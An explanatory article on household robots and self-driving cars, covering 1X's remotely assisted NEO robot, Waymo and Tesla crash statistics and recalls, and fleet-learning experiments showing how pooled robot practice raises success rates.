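The robotics company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot that cannot yet do every chore by itself. It costs $20,000 to buy through early access or $499 a month by subscription. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that NEO will arrive with what 1X calls basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise it on unfamiliar or more complicated tasks. The company says deliveries in the United States start in 2026.

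A video of NEO doing a chore is weak evidence that it can do the chore alone, because a remote operator may be controlling it. Rivière and Denain judged that its plant-watering demonstration did not appear to be autonomous. Remote operation also affects owners' privacy, since a stranger may be looking through the robot's cameras. Market Business News advises buyers to find out when an operator connects and what the robot records.

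Remote help could make an unreliable robot useful. Suppose a family gives its robot three chores a day. At Helix 2.5's success rate, it would fail about nine times a week. If an operator could fix each failure in five minutes, the family would need about six and a half minutes of help a day, and one person on an eight-hour shift could in principle cover some 70 homes. In practice, the calls would cluster after breakfast and dinner. The robot would also have to detect its own failures, since it would not call for help if it misclassified a crumpled duvet as straight.

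### What 56% means for a household

Many of the failures would hardly bother anyone, such as a towel folded with its corners two inches apart. A robot that collects 14 toys and leaves one under the sofa fails by Figure's rules, but it has saved a parent most of the work. If errors were independent and the robot kept going after a miss, a failed attempt would leave one or two toys on the floor.

Other failures need someone to step in immediately, such as when the robot drags the duvet towards a lit candle or backs towards a toddler. Figure's success rate counts both a safety stop like this and a forgotten toy as the same kind of failure, so 56% understates how useful the robot is to an owner who tolerates small mistakes, and is a poor measure of its danger. Rivière and Denain think a robot priced at around $20,000 would find a large market if it could fold laundry and clean with more than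 90% reliability. Buyers could care more about a rare injury than about ordinary failures in the other 10% of tasks.

A family would learn little about that risk even from 420 trials without an accident. By the rule of three, those trials would rule out only accident rates above about one in 140. A robot doing three chores a day could still have an accident about every seven weeks.

No published test has left a general household robot unattended in an occupied home for months. DYNA's towel-folding test comes closest in duration, but a commercial laundry has uniform items and no children. In a home, cameras get greasy, the robot's fingers wear down, and people bring in new obstacles, such as a suitcase in the hall or a pet. Failures may also be concentrated in certain homes. An average success rate of 56% could mean that every home gets roughly that rate, or that some get 90% while others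 get 20% and see the same failure repeatedly.

Figure also barred the robot from adapting to the homes it visited, which was right for a test of generalisation, but an owner would have no reason to do the same. A robot that struggles with a slippery duvet could practise with it the next day, so its first-day success rate may be a poor guide to how well it works after a month.

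## What has self-driving shown about learning on real roads?

The history of self-driving cars is the best available evidence of how long the real-world feedback loop takes and what slows it down. Developers have worked on these cars for more than two decades, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic. Household robots have too short a record to show how much a machine improves over years of daily use.

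### From the desert to paying passengers

In March 2004, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best vehicle covered just over 7 miles of the 142-mile course. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won. The organisers kept the public off the course, so a bad decision would at worst wreck a vehicle, but the teams also learned nothing about how to handle pedestrians or oncoming traffic.

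Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and later turned it into Waymo. On public roads, a safety driver sat behind the wheel and took over when the car was about to make a mistake. This made testing in traffic acceptable, but driving twice as many miles took about twice as many hours of paid work. Also, once the driver took over, engineers could only estimate what the car would have done.

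The methods of the time also limited progress, and driving more miles would have done little to fix that. Levine told Patel that perception "was not in a good place in 2009". He said a partly hand-engineered system could give a very good demonstration, but developers got stuck when they tried to make it work more widely.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Without a safety driver, each mile needed less labour, but nobody in the car could correct a mistake. Waymo needed much stronger evidence of safety before adding more cars, and it expanded slowly. By early 2023, 14 years after the project began, its cars had driven their first million miles with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2023).

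Driverless mileage then grew very fast. The total reached 7.14 million miles in October 2023, the cut-off for a study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, and 127 million in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026 it was 271.3 million in just five metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's safety page. The fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to EVwire (2026), so it matches its first million miles in less than two days.

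Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the last. Their explanation fits the years up to 2023 better than the years since. Caution kept the rounds small until Waymo had a safety record, which then justified much larger ones.

Other limits matter more now. Waymo maps an area in detail before it offers rides there, and regulators can restrict where its cars go. Cost is also a limit. Paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. Waymo still collects driving experience on those miles but earns no fares.

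### How the cars compare with human drivers

The table gives Waymo's crash rates per million driverless miles up to June 2026. They include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

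The human figures come from police crash reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, on the kinds of road Waymo uses, except freeways. Waymo's statisticians adjust them to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this increase, the human rate would fall to about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

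Waymo's percentages imply about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With a count that small, chance could easily have doubled or halved it, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%. These crashes include both deaths and serious injuries, so the count doesn't show how the cars compare on deaths alone. Waymo's cars have now driven more than the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but that figure assumed no deaths.

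The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid most collisions at intersections but has less control over being hit from behind.

IIHS made its own comparison, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. The researchers first removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes. Because companies have to report scrapes involving driverless cars that people would never mention, the researchers then kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower overall,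 close to Waymo's own figure.

This check is valuable but not fully independent. The mileage came from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily, and Waymo's safety page quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Research Partners". IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark after 7.14 million miles, compared with 82% after 271.3 million. Waymo may still have learned in between, since the early figure rests on about three crashes and the cars now drive in more cities. But the figures suggest that most of the later experience has gone into driving in more places at about the same level of safety.

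### Waymo's miles and Tesla's

Waymo owns its cars, which carry cameras, radar and lidar. Its June 2026 recall of its main driving system covered only 3,871 of them. In uncertain situations, a car can send a question to a remote worker, who gives information or advice but doesn't steer. Waymo can inspect the recordings of any incident and update the whole fleet within a couple of weeks.

Tesla has collected data from millions of its customers' cars, which now rely mainly on cameras. Many owners use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that they have to watch constantly. They act as unpaid safety drivers, so Tesla avoids the cost that held Google back. Tesla can also search for rare scenes in far more places than Waymo's cars visit. When an owner takes over, Tesla gets a recording of a possible mistake. But the owner may only have wanted a different parking space, and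 the takeover prevents Tesla from finding out whether the software would have recovered on its own.

Tesla's driverless service is still small. The company reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). Waymo drives more miles than that in a week. Tesla's total excludes rides with a safety monitor on board.

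By the rule of three, no injury crashes in 3.11 million miles would rule out a rate above about 0.96 per million miles. That is well below the human benchmark on Waymo's page, though the benchmark comes from different areas. A fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have no injury crashes in 3.11 million miles about one time in eight, so this result does not show that Tesla has matched Waymo. Tesla's cars also drove in easier conditions, mostly on slow streets and in car parks.

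The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph. Four involve the Cybercab, a model built for the service that began public rides in Austin in the summer of 2026, and none of those four caused injuries. Another four Cybercab crashes happened in September with a test driver at the wheel, including one at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. Two of these caused minor injuries. Tesla had the descriptions of these crashes withheld as confidential, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault.

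The claim of zero injuries is open to question. In September a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two passengers reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Whether this contradicts Tesla's claim depends on whether a safety monitor was in the car and on what the company counts as an injury.

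The customer cars have a worse record. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's analysis, counts 414 airbag crashes off the highway with Tesla's driver assistance between January and September 2026, up 186% in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160%. Some of that increase comes from more driving. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles driven, and city driving, which is harder, also grew as a share of the total.

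Waymo reached large-scale driverless service before Tesla, even though Tesla's much larger fleet gave it far more driving data. This suggests that a system learns more from each mile when lidar measures the distances and the data show the results of the system's own decisions. But the companies also differ in their maps, their service areas, the speeds they allow, the year they removed the driver and how much risk they accept. Any of these could explain much of Waymo's lead. A fair test would train the same car once on each kind of data, and neither company has published such a test. Tesla's driverless miles are evidence that cameras and customer data are enough for driverless operation at least on slow streets.

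### Three rare situations and their repairs

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped, then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo attributed this to a software release of 20 August that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars already avoided blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it move.

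So the cars had seen the bus, but a change to one ability had disrupted a decision that depended on that ability. This is why evidence about an old policy can't be assumed to apply to a new one.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of a car illegally passing a school bus on 22 September, about a week after the software release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company started installing a fix on 5 November, 44 days after the first case, and finished on 17 November. The cars had not hit anyone, but Waymo knew of 12 police citations. NHTSA had opened its own investigation in October after an incident in Georgia, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

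A large fleet helps find such faults. NHTSA (2025) estimated that Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week at the time, so 12 citations in seven weeks come to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. A single car driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than five years to cover that distance. The fleet could also test a fix quickly. Under the rule of three, 3.6 million miles without a citation would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. The fleet could drive those miles in two weeks, though the test would only work if schools were open and someone was watching the buses for violations.

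The violations continued after the fix. Axios reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly and sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

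In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Even if the problem does not recur, the repair took about six months rather than eight weeks.

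Freeway roadworks have been harder to fix. Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company suspended all freeway driving the next day (The American Bazaar, 2026). According to the recall report filed with NHTSA (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

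Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, 66 days after the first event, and returned to freeways in July. The repair held for about four months. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. Meanwhile, the company is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, a return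 to the safety drivers of its early years.

A third recall concerned flooded roads. On faster roads, a car that had detected water too deep to cross might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA confirmed in a letter (2026) that by 20 April 2026 Waymo had tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, but had not finished developing a permanent remedy. Cars still entered flooded streets, and in May the company paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas. Keeping cars away from floods is responsible, but it also gives Waymo less real experience of floods to use in developing the remedy.

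### Does each new city take less time?

Waymo began public driverless service in Phoenix 11 years after Google's project started. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024, according to IIHS. By November 2026 Waymo served 15 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Three of them, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, opened at the start of September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo had announced the Tampa service the previous November, a little over nine months before public rides began.

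Existing services are also growing faster. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo set out in late October 2026 to add nearly 250 square miles across five regions within about a week.

These dates show that expansion has sped up, but learning is only one possible reason. Waymo now has more money, staff and cars, so it can prepare several cities at once even if each takes as much work as before. Its newest vehicle, the Ojai, is also cheaper to deploy and better equipped for bad weather. A more direct measure of learning would be how many miles the cars must drive with a safety driver in each new city before they meet the same safety standard.

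The crash rates are better evidence that skill carries over. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin and 87% fewer in Atlanta, both newer cities, compared with 71% fewer in Phoenix, where its cars have driven the most. If every city required fresh learning, the newer cities should have worse results. The human benchmarks differ a lot between cities, which affects these percentages, but Waymo's own injury rate is also slightly lower in Austin than in Phoenix.

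Waymo's cars have moved successfully from city to city, but they have twice had to leave freeways within a year of starting to drive on them. Their skill apparently transfers more easily to another city's streets than to a different kind of road, where speeds are higher and workers may be on foot in a closed lane.

### Will household robots improve faster than cars?

Patel asked Levine why robots wouldn't repeat this history, with a good demonstration in five years and then another ten years before anyone could rely on them. Levine's median estimate for when a robot will run a household by itself is about 2030, five years after the interview.

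He gave two main reasons for expecting robots to be quicker. One is that many household mistakes do little harm and can be corrected. Most parents would let a child try washing the dishes unsupervised, but nobody would put a teenager alone in a car to work out how to drive. A car that misjudges a junction may get no second attempt, while a robot that folds a T-shirt badly can usually see the result and fold it again, so it finishes the job and gains an example of how to recover.

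His other reason is that robots can now start with some common sense, meaning they can guess what will happen without experiencing it first. A model trained on text and images can read a sign about a slippery floor and infer that somebody may fall, which no self-driving car could do in 2009. People working alongside a robot can also correct it in words. While developing π0.5, Levine's team found that once the model was good enough, telling the robot to pick up the cup and put it in the sink gave it information it could use to improve.

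Levine argues that household robots can start learning from real use earlier than self-driving cars can, although he calls handling objects a much harder problem than driving in some ways and accepts that some of it is dangerous. A car that crashes once a month is useless, but plenty of people might keep a robot that breaks a plate once a month, and it would keep learning as they used it.

Patel doubted that better models were enough. He pointed out that video, language data and transformers, the networks behind language models, had been available for years, yet large companies including Google and Meta had still struggled to build robots with them. He also saw no obvious feedback loop through which widely used language models were learning every job in the economy. Levine replied that people already use what they see in deployment to improve the models, and that an automatic version of this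 process was close.

Waymo's recent failures do not fit the argument from common sense easily. The company's perception systems have improved since 2009, and it can generate rare road scenes with its own world model. But its cars drove away from a waiting school bus because the software determined that they were in the way, and they slowed for deep water without stopping. In both cases the car detected the important thing but weighed it wrongly against something else. A household robot could similarly identify a floor as slippery and still cross it too fast to get dinner ready on time.

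The argument that mistakes do little harm is stronger, but it applies to handling plates and T-shirts, not to handling hot oil near a child. The feedback loop could therefore start early and run fast for most chores, but slow down for the few where an owner most needs to trust the robot.

Collecting data was also easier with cars than with robots because people already drove every day. Tesla could record ordinary driving on a huge scale in vehicles its customers had paid for. People don't already use robot arms to cook dinner, so robotics companies have to build and deploy the machines before they can collect data from them, or find a way to learn from people doing chores by hand.

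## Can robots that pool their experience learn fast enough?

A company with a hundred kitchen robots can train a single policy on the experience of all of them, an approach called *fleet learning*. Every robot runs a copy of the policy and records what its cameras see and how it moves. After each attempt at a task, a person or a success detector marks it as a success or a failure. The recordings go to a central computer, which updates the policy and sends the new version to every robot. If one robot finds a way to lift a wine glass without knocking over the glass next to it, the other 99 may be able to do the same after the next update. Waymo's car fleet improves in a similar way.

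At Google, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, pooled data from 6 to 14 robot arms running at a time and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. The arms started with random movements, which made up about half of the attempts and picked something up 10% to 30% of the time, depending on the objects. A network chose the movements for the rest, and the researchers updated it four times during collection.

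With ten arms, that is about 1,300 attempts per arm per day, or nearly one a minute around the clock. Grasping suits this kind of practice unusually well. The arms worked over bins with sloped sides, so a dropped object usually stayed within reach for the next attempt. The system could also score each attempt automatically, since fingers that had not closed completely were probably holding something. People only had to switch the system on and change the objects from time to time. In 2018, Google's QT-Opt applied reinforcement learning to grasping on a large scale, but it too learned a short task largely from scratch.

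### Learning from good and bad attempts

Robots now start with much more skill. Physical Intelligence trained its π∗0.6 model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations before letting it practise, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π∗0.6*. The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes while people marked each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over by remote control to correct a mistake.

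To learn from these attempts, the company trains a value function that predicts how many steps remain until the task is finished. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps. Suppose the prediction is 900 steps when the robot reaches for the coffee. If the prediction is 820 after 50 steps, the robot is 30 steps ahead of the expected 850, so its movements were better than usual. If the robot fumbles and the prediction rises to 1,100, its movements were worse than usual.

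During training, each movement gets a text label, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and the policy learns to imitate both kinds along with their labels. Human corrections always get the positive label. At work, the robot always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that had that label in training. This lets the company train on bad attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them.

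Practice more than doubled the robots' successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut the failure rate by about half or more. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These gains are useful, but each of Karpathy's nines requires a tenfold cut in failures, and halving the failure rate is only about a third of that on a logarithmic scale.

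Amin and colleagues found that a single round of practice often produced a large improvement. They also explain that corrections alone would not have been enough, because a person taking over disrupts the robot's attempt, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections do little to make a robot faster.

### Sixteen robots, eight tasks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot. Four robots did four restocking tasks involving shelves, fridges and freezers. The other twelve made tea, juice or cocktails, or packed shoes into a box. These longer tasks usually took three to five minutes each.

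A robot received a reward of 1 if it completed the whole task and 0 otherwise, so the training method had to determine which movements had helped. A network called a *critic* estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success. Training the critic also requires an estimate of how promising the next situation is.

Suppose the recordings contain ten attempts to pour from a full teapot, of which seven spilled and three went well. The average outcome makes holding a full teapot look like a bad position, although a good policy could pour cleanly nearly every time. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the whole range of the critic's scores for the recorded movements, and use a score near the top of that range. During practice, they use about the 90th percentile when the predicted scores lie close together and a lower percentile when they are widely scattered, because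 a high score is then less trustworthy. The policy learns to make movements that the critic rates highly.

The table compares this method with others that started from the same model.

| Training | Restocking | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| Imitation with human corrections (HG-DAgger) | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| Physical Intelligence's labelling method | 95% | 77% | 85% |
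| Wang and colleagues' method, old recordings only | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| The same method after fleet practice | 99% | 91% | 95% |

Four hours of practice, about 60 robot-hours, raised the robots' score on long tasks from 79% to 91%. But the robots had already been trained on 652.5 hours of recordings, including 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail.

The value learning method also mattered. The policy scored only 78% on long tasks after the same practice when it was trained with a simpler version that predicted a single, already optimistic number for each situation.

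The comparison with Physical Intelligence's method is less certain. That method had two rounds of about 60 robot-hours and still scored lower, but Wang and colleagues had adapted it to learn eight tasks at once. They used the same threshold for a "positive" movement in every task, while Physical Intelligence sets one for each. The company's own engineers might have achieved a higher score with it.

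The 95% also combines two kinds of score. For restocking, it is the share of attempts that succeeded. For the long tasks, it is an average over the steps of each task, with half a point for a step that needed a second try or had a minor flaw. These scores alone don't show how often the robot finished a long task. If it failed 9% of steps outright and independently, it would finish a five-step task 62% of the time and an eight-step task 47% of the time. If it lost points only for second tries and minor flaws, it would finish every task.

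In an eight-hour run, a finished episode typically reached the training computer in 41 seconds, and a new policy reached a robot in 38 seconds. Most of the waiting in fleet learning is therefore for the robots to do the work. Tasks like saving leftovers also involve a delay before the outcome is known.

### Using failures to choose what to copy

In October 2026, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI reported results from a larger fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. In their approach, Collective Experience Learning, they first trained a policy on demonstrations and human corrections. The robots then practised with no further demonstrations or corrections, and the policy learned only by imitating their successful attempts.

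Failures determined which parts of those successes the policy trained on most. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It then found the ten most similar moments in the fleet's successful episodes by comparing camera images and joint positions. The policy trained on those moments, plus about a second before and after each, more often than on the rest. If the lid of a phone box toppled while a robot was closing it, for example, the policy trained more on recordings of robots that had put the lid on properly.

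Yu and colleagues tested this choice with 16 robots packing phones. The starting policy succeeded in 79.2% of trials. Its success rate fell to 64.2% when it copied randomly chosen successes, but rose to 86.7% when failures guided which successes it copied.

The method also needs at least one robot in the fleet to have succeeded from a similar position, or the policy has nothing useful to copy. And it depends on sensible labels. Levine told Heater about a robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it again. A person who checked only the drying rack might mark that as a success, and the policy would learn to copy it.

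The final tests used 120 trials per task, split between two robots that had not contributed training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Before practice | After practice | People steering the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding T-shirts | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
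| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The robots did better than the six people who steered them remotely, even though the policy had started by imitating people. Practice can therefore make a robot better than its demonstrators. But the operators' skill varied a lot. One packed 5 of 20 phones correctly, while two others packed 19 each. Remote control is also awkward, so people using their own hands would be much harder to beat.

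Yu and colleagues also beat a version of Physical Intelligence's method, which reached 75.0% on phone packing. That version learned from only 458 new attempts, while the 96 robots made 9,834, so much of the difference may come from the amount of practice.

### Did more robots mean faster learning?

For phone packing, the researchers repeated the training with six fleet sizes. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet collected more experience in the same day.

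| Robots | Failures in 120 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 25 | 79.2% |
| 4 | 59 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 35 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 9 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 6 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 2 | 98.3% |

The two smallest fleets made the policy worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that a few robots don't collect enough varied successes to match the failures they run into. In phone charging, practice with two robots also lowered success, from 60% to 40%, although 16 robots raised it to 97.5%.

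Between 4 robots and 96, doubling the fleet roughly halved the failures. If this continued, reaching a failure rate of one in a thousand would take about 2,000 robots practising for a day, or the 96 robots about three weeks. Six results on one task are too few for a reliable forecast, and rarer failures may be harder to fix. Still, three weeks would be fast for a task that never changes.

The 96 robots practised for just under seven hours, which comes to 660 robot-hours. One robot practising eight hours a day would have needed 82 days to do as much. This is good evidence against the fourth step of the argument, at least for tasks that take a few minutes and have a clear result. The researchers didn't test whether four robots would do as well if they practised 24 times as long. They might do worse, because every robot is slightly different and a large fleet covers more of those differences.

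### Two failures in 120 trials

With 118 successes in 120 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 94% to 99.5%, so the robot might fail anywhere from once in 200 attempts to once in 17. The improvement from 79.2% is much too large to be luck, but luck could easily explain the difference in results between 64 robots and 96.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the robot damages a phone once in a thousand attempts, it has an 89% chance of completing 120 trials without damaging any. By the rule of three, 120 trials without damage would only rule out failure rates above about one in 40.

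Testing on only two robots adds to the uncertainty. During training, some robots succeeded in most episodes while others failed in most, so a third test robot might have done noticeably worse.

At 24 episodes a minute, the whole fleet could test a fixed policy far more thoroughly in about two hours, but someone would have to check nearly 3,000 attempts and reset after each one.

### The people behind the robots

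The 96-robot fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average. Yu and colleagues counted 30 faults on 22 robots, most of them computer or network problems rather than broken hardware. The system restarted each affected robot's software while the others kept working, so faults took up only 1.3% of the fleet's time. The researchers estimate that the fleet would have collected only a third as many episodes if every update had waited for every robot to finish an episode.

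People were a bigger constraint. The method removed the need for skilled corrections, but operators still had to label every result, put the phones, chargers and boxes back in place, and watch for safety problems. The whole fleet stopped for an hour while they had lunch. Outside the break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any one time, and resets probably account for much of the difference. If each label and reset took one minute, the fleet would need 24 people working without a pause, or one for every four robots. At that ratio, a thousand robots would need 250 people.

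In a home, the family would do some of the resetting by using the table again at the next meal, but this happens slowly. Each robot in the experiment made about 100 attempts in a day, while a family might need its table cleared three times. It would take nearly 3,300 homes to produce as many episodes in a day as the 96 robots did. The robots' owners would also have to report whether each attempt had gone well, or rely on a success detector.

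The experiment was much more uniform than 3,300 homes would be. All the robots were the same model and worked at one site. They packed the same set of items into the same kind of box. The T-shirts came in three colours and lay flat on a table. In a home, a robot may fail because of a drawer that no other family owns, and then no other robot's success will closely match that failure.

Homes also have slower connections than the site, which had a dedicated 30-gigabit link to the cloud. A recording of one three-minute phone-packing episode takes up 1.58 gigabytes, which would take more than ten minutes to upload from a home at 20 megabits a second. Engineers could compress the video or send only the failures and a few successes, but the method relies on copying successes, which requires detailed recordings of them.

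### How to get the first robots working

Robots have to be useful before people will buy enough of them to gather experience at scale. Goldberg (2025) writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of recordings of remotely controlled robots that he knew of amounted to about one year. At that rate, he says, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away.

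His calculation assumes that robots need as much data as language models and that nobody collects it any faster. Neither has to be true. The 96-robot fleet could record a year of data in about two weeks, and a million robots working eight hours a day could record 100,000 years of data in less than four months. But it would be hard to get a million robots into use before they are good enough to sell.

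Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and using conventional engineering to fill the gaps in what robots have learned. Engineers build separate parts that, for example, calculate the arm's position or plan its path, instead of using one network to turn images into movements. They can test and replace each part on its own. This approach makes the robot reliable enough for paid work before it has much data, and the work then supplies the data.

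His example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Its machines sort parcels. They drop one a few times an hour, and a person steps in. By his account, the company collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. That is about one parcel for every seven seconds of robot time, which is believable. Ambi has since used the data to help its machines learn to stack parcels, a very different task.

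It is less clear how much a parcel-sorting robot's experience helps a kitchen robot. Levine told Heater that a model may have little left to learn from some very repetitive jobs after a few hours. He prefers jobs that the robot can do fairly well but that still produce unexpected failures. Customers who pay for reliable work usually don't want those failures. Narrow jobs can therefore pay for the first robots without providing the varied experience that robots need to work in homes, unless companies keep moving on to harder jobs.

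Levine told Heater in May 2026 that his company's deployments were experiments. One robot assembled boxes at a chocolate factory across the street, and another made coffee in the office. He argued that collecting real-world data is easier than many researchers assume and that each new skill will let robots do more jobs. 1X is trying to skip the narrow jobs by having remote operators assist its NEO home robot, so families can get some use out of it while it learns.

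### Who would share the recordings?

Differences in hardware may be less of a problem than they seem. Levine said that Physical Intelligence had not needed to do anything special to control different robots with the same model. The model outputs about 38 numbers, enough for the most complicated robot the company has used, and the extra ones are set to zero for simpler robots. It identifies the kind of robot from the camera images. The earlier results for π0.5, which learned a lot from robots with other bodies, support his account. But both AgiBot experiments used a single type of robot for training and testing, so they don't show how well practice on one robot carries over to another with different fingers.

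Privacy could limit sharing more. To learn from a failure in somebody's kitchen, the company needs a recording of that kitchen, and the cameras may also catch children, visitors or letters on the table. The owner can agree to this when buying the robot, but guests have not. If a family later asks the company to delete the recordings, it can remove the files, but the policy will already have learned from them. Training on a computer in the home would keep the video there, but it would need expensive hardware, and the updates it sent out could still reveal something about the family.

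Competition divides the data further. Research groups have pooled recordings from many robots in Open X-Embodiment, but a company whose robots are already at work has good reason to keep its recordings from its rivals. Going by the phone-packing results, six companies with 16 robots each would have policies that fail about 13% of the time, while a single company with all 96 robots would have one that fails less than 2%.

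## Can recordings of people supply the missing data?

People wash glasses, fold towels and clear tables every day. If robots could learn from recordings of this work, a company could collect training data before it had a fleet of robots.

### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg gets his figure of 100,000 years by measuring a vision-language model's training data in reading and viewing time, citing a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. At 250 words a minute, 100,000 years of nonstop reading comes to about 13 trillion words. Goldberg compares the 100,000 years with about one year of teleoperated robot data because robots need video combined with motion commands, which the internet doesn't offer.

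The comparison shows how small robot datasets were in 2025, but it is a poor forecast. An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of video, because a minute of reading supplies 250 words while a minute of ordinary video supplies 1,800 images, most of them nearly identical. A robot can also start with a vision-language model that has already learned from all that text, so the robot data needs to add only what the text lacks. Nobody knows how much robot data is enough.

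Collection has also sped up a great deal. One hundred thousand years is about 876 million hours. The table shows how long it would take to record that many hours at different rates.

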